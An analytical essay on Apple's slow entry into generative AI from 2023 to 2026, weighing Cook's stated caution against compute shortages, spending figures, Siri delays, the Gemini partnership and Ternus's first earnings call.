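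At the meeting, Cook promised shareholders that Apple would "break new ground" in AI, according to a Bloomberg report in the Daily Maverick. He also said Apple would disclose more about its generative AI plans later that year, according to ChannelNews' *Apple Shareholders Reject AI-Disclosure Proposal*, which cited Reuters.

Apple published four principles for responsible AI that June, together with a technical description of the models behind Apple Intelligence. It promised to build tools that meet users' needs, to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and bias, to look for possible misuse and harm at every stage of development, and to protect privacy. As part of the privacy principle, it said it did not train its models on users' private data. That is a definite commitment, but the other three principles describe good intentions and set no test that a product must pass before release.

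The principles gave the shareholders some of the ethical guidance they had asked for, but not the report on how Apple used AI in its own operations. Like the White House signature, they came when Apple had a product to promote. That timing is expected given Apple's usual habits, but it is also compatible with real concern, since a company with no chatbot has less to make promises about. Apple published nothing in 2023 that would let an outsider distinguish concern from habit.

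## What later evidence shows

Nothing that has come out since 2023 reveals what Cook privately thought about chatbots. There is much better evidence about what Apple could build at the time, which helps in judging whether the company had anything worth holding back.

### What Apple had in 2023

Cook was telling the truth when he told analysts in August 2023 that Apple's research included generative AI. In July, Bloomberg had reported that Apple had an internal chatbot, "Apple GPT", and had built its own framework for making large language models, called Ajax. 9to5Mac (2023) repeated Bloomberg's claim that Apple was "aiming to make a significant AI-related announcement next year", which turned out to be right.

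But employees told Bloomberg that the chatbot essentially copied ChatGPT, Bard and Bing and had no new features. Offering such a tool to hundreds of millions of iPhone owners would also have taken far more computing power than letting some staff try it.

Apple seems to have been short of computing power. Mickle (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What's Wrong With Apple?* that in early 2023 Apple's data centres had about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train language models, and that these were more than five years old. Its largest rivals were buying hundreds of thousands of new ones. Cook approved a plan to double the AI team's chip budget, but Maestri, the finance chief, cut the increase to less than half of what Cook had approved, according to Mickle's unnamed sources.

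A month later, Gurman and Bennett (2025) reported in Bloomberg's *Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI* that Apple Intelligence had not even been an idea before ChatGPT came out, and that senior executives had been reluctant to spend heavily on AI without knowing what product would come of it. That reluctance was deliberate in a sense, but it was about money and had little to do with bias or misinformation.

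Both articles depend on insiders, some of whom may have wanted to blame colleagues for what was by then a public failure. Apple's June 2024 announcement is firmer evidence. Apple Intelligence could write and summarise using Apple's own models, but it offered to send harder questions to ChatGPT. Apple would have had little reason to do that if it had a competitive chatbot of its own.

### Whether the investment showed up in the accounts

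On the day of the August 2023 call, Cook told Reuters that Apple was investing a lot in AI and that "it is showing up in the R&D spending that you're looking at". Apple had spent $22.61 billion on research and development in the first nine months of its fiscal year, $3.12 billion or about 16% more than a year earlier. (9to5Mac gave this as the figure for a single quarter, which can't be right, because all of Apple's operating expenses that quarter came to $13.4 billion.)

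Apple's research spending did increase, but its growth was slowing. On the call that day, Erik Woodring of Morgan Stanley said research spending had grown by less than 10% for the first time since early 2007, and he asked what Apple was doing to cut costs. According to Snell's transcript, Maestri replied that the company had slowed spending and hiring in several areas, but that research was still growing faster than other costs. So most of the growth Cook pointed to dated from earlier in the year, and Apple was spending more cautiously just as its rivals were rushing into generative AI.

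It is also unclear how much of the growth in research spending was for AI. In November, Cook named AI as only one of several causes, and Maestri added that some of the spending had also helped raise Apple's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells. That sounds more like Apple's work on its own chips than on language models, since Apple had no chatbot to sell.

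Apple's research spending rose sharply in fiscal 2026, by $11.22 billion, or about 32%, to $45.77 billion, according to a MacRumors article quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results*. Kevan Parekh, who had succeeded Maestri as finance chief, had said in April that AI investment would come on top of the spending already planned for Apple's products. By comparison, the 2023 figures are weak support for Cook's claim, because they would look much the same whether Apple's generative AI effort was large or small.

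Spending on data centres appears separately, as capital spending, and Apple's was moving in the opposite direction from its rivals'. On the February 2024 call, Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo pointed out that Apple's capital spending had fallen over the past year and asked whether generative AI would change that. According to Snell's transcript, Maestri answered that "we will never under-invest in the business" and gave no figure. Jones reported that spring that Apple typically spent about $10 billion a year, while Alphabet had just spent $12 billion in three months.

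This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Maestri had explained in November that Apple shares some of its data-centre investment with partners, so its own accounts don't show all the computing power it uses. But the low spending fits Mickle's account of a team short of chips.

Apple therefore had research and a prototype in 2023, but almost certainly no chatbot that could have competed with ChatGPT. Kuo was right on this point when he called Apple "significantly behind" that August.

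### From Apple Intelligence to Siri AI

Cook brought up AI himself on 1 February 2024, after leaving it out of his opening remarks on all four calls of 2023. He said that Apple was spending "a tremendous amount of time and effort" on it and would share details later in the year. When Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs asked for more, Cook said that Apple's way had always been "to do work and then talk about work", according to Snell.

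Apple was less cautious in June 2024, when it presented a new Siri as part of Apple Intelligence. This Siri would understand what was on the user's screen, draw on their messages and emails, and carry out tasks inside apps. The first Apple Intelligence features, including writing tools and notification summaries, reached iPhones in October 2024, but the new Siri did not. On 7 March 2025 Apple admitted that it was taking longer than expected and would arrive "in the coming year". Customers sued that month, claiming that Apple had sold them phones by advertising features that did not exist, and Apple later settled.

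The features that Apple did release also had problems. In December 2024 the BBC complained that iPhone owners had received an Apple Intelligence summary of its news alerts containing the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the next month. Misinformation was one of the two dangers Cook had named on television in June 2023, and it still appeared in one of Apple's first generative AI products after an extra year and a half.

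In Cook's defense, Apple withdrew the news summaries within weeks and refused to release a Siri that didn't work. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in interviews in June 2025 that the first version of the new Siri had not been reliable enough for customers. Holding it back was the right decision, but Apple had already promised and advertised it, so the delay was hardly part of a plan to wait until the technology was ready.

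Apple eventually turned to a rival, Google, for help. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. On 8 June Apple presented the result, called Siri AI. Its models were custom-built with Google and adapted to run on Apple's devices and servers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%*.

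The arrangement with Google weakens one defence of Cook's caution, that Apple needed longer because it likes to own the main technologies in its products, since after three years it still needed Google's. But the arrangement also counts against Laura Martin's claim in September 2023 that late entrants to language models "are doomed". A latecomer could license a good model from a company that had already paid to develop one. Apple did not have to wait until 2026 to do that, as it had made a similar, smaller arrangement with OpenAI in 2024.

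Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026, more than three years after Cook's "deliberate and thoughtful" remark and 27 months after it first showed the new Siri. The release was a beta for users in the United States aged 13 and over. Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October. Some of its marketing material also lists English versions in other countries, as Rijo points out.

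Some analysts liked Siri AI's new features, but it "lagged well behind" the leading chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Herrera (2026), in *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over*. It also trailed newer products called agents, from Meta and others, which can shop or check a bank statement on their own. Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America told Herrera that Siri AI was "much more capable and functional" than before, but asked how Apple would improve it further.

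Apple has published little that would help anyone judge for themselves. Ternus told analysts that Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, but that figure covers both the old and new Siri, and he didn't say how many people use Siri AI.

Waiting may have helped most with privacy, although Cook did not name privacy among his worries in 2023. Ternus said that Apple had built Siri AI so that "no one can access users' data, not even Apple", and he returned to the point in three of his answers. If the protection works as he described, it benefits users, and designing it may well have taken time.

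After a long wait, iPhone owners got a much better Siri, but it was still not as good as the assistants Apple's rivals already offered. A chatbot rushed out in 2023 might have been worse for Apple and its customers than no chatbot. The false news summaries make that plausible, but nobody can test it.

### What being late cost Apple

Apple's sales show almost no sign of damage. Apple reported record revenue of $479 billion for fiscal 2026, up 15% from the year before and 25% from fiscal 2023. The company was worth $4.9 trillion on 2 November 2026, Herrera reported, compared with about $3.07 trillion in December 2023.

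Apple also avoided the heavy capital spending of other large technology companies. That October, Fortune reported that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Apple's capital spending in fiscal 2025 was about $12.7 billion, less than a tenth of Meta's maximum.

The best argument that Apple did well to stay out of the race to spend on AI comes from a commentator named Bourne, in the Guardian's report on the November results, which Tsai quotes. Bourne said that Apple's "tepid approach" to spending on AI infrastructure had helped preserve its cash flow, while investors were uneasy about its rivals' huge investments. Bourne also thought that partnerships with companies such as Alphabet could strengthen Apple's AI without the same financial risk.

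In the spring of 2024, investors punished Apple for doing too little about AI and Meta for spending too much on it. Apple's shares fell 8% in the first four months of the year while the Nasdaq index rose 5%, and Jones wrote that the lack of an AI plan was part of the reason. In late April, Meta's shares dropped 17% within hours of the company saying that its capital spending, driven by AI, could reach $40 billion.

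Siri AI came out twelve days before fiscal 2026 ended, so Apple earned nearly all of that year's record revenue without it. People were evidently willing to buy iPhones with a poor assistant, which suggests the delay did little harm to sales. But the sales don't show that the delay helped or that Cook's caution was wise, and a good Siri in 2024 might have sold more phones.

Other things explain much of the growth. Apple had recently raised many of its prices, and Snell (2026) pointed out in *He admit it!* that outsiders can't tell how much of the extra revenue came from higher prices, because Apple no longer says how many devices it sells. The Wall Street Journal attributed much of the final quarter's growth to the price increases, according to *AI*, a newsletter by the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), who is not related to Apple's finance chief. Growth had also slowed, from 16% in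 the June quarter to 12% in the September quarter.

Being late to generative AI may also hurt Apple in the future. The investor Gene Munster called personalised agents "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem". If people rely on an agent to do their shopping and booking, they may care less about which phone it runs on. Axios raised a similar worry about rivals' assistants in 2023. Three years of healthy iPhone sales do not show whether that worry was justified, because agents of this kind are so new.

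### Ternus's first call

The view that Apple was behind in AI was still common when Cook handed over to Ternus and became executive chairman on 1 September 2026. The headline of Reuters' *Cook Hands Apple To Ternus* (2026) called the company bigger and richer "but catching up in AI race". A day earlier, Herrera had listed the Siri updates among Apple's recent misfires in *Apple's new era* (2026) and wondered whether the company needed a leader who could move faster in AI.

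Ternus held his first earnings call as chief executive on 2 November. He brought up AI in his opening remarks and gave the dates and languages of the Siri AI release. Analysts also learned something about how Apple might make money from AI, which Sidney Ho and Harsh Kumar had asked Cook about in 2023. Siri AI answers some questions on the phone and sends others to data centres, where each one costs Apple money. Rijo reported that heavy users will be able to pay for more. Subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan, already get a larger daily allowance, according to Snell.

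AI had also become a visible expense. Apple expected operating expenses of $20.4 billion to $20.8 billion in the December quarter, up 11% to 13% from a year earlier. Parekh, the finance chief, attributed the rise to research and development, "in particular AI". He also expected gross margin to fall from 47.9% to between 45% and 46%, mostly because of expensive memory chips but partly because of the cost of expanding Siri AI.

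Ternus sounded much like Cook on agents. He called them "promising tools for users", but warned that people must understand exactly what they are giving an agent access to, and he stressed security and privacy. He said Siri was "primarily request-based today", meaning it acts only when asked, though Apple had designed it to be able to do more over time. He gave few details about what would come next. Munster concluded that Apple's executives "don't want to talk about personalized agents".

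Ternus's warning was more specific than Cook's "number of issues". An agent that can read someone's email and spend their money can do serious damage if it makes a mistake or a criminal tricks it, and users can judge that risk for themselves. But the warning also suited Apple, because it had no such agent to sell.

A week later Chawake (2026), in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*, wrote that Ternus was pressing Apple's engineers to speed up their AI plans, and that a Siri able to act as an agent could arrive as early as 2027. Apple has not confirmed this. If true, Ternus was urging caution in public while hurrying his engineers in private. He may have meant both, since he could worry about the technology and still want Apple to catch up.
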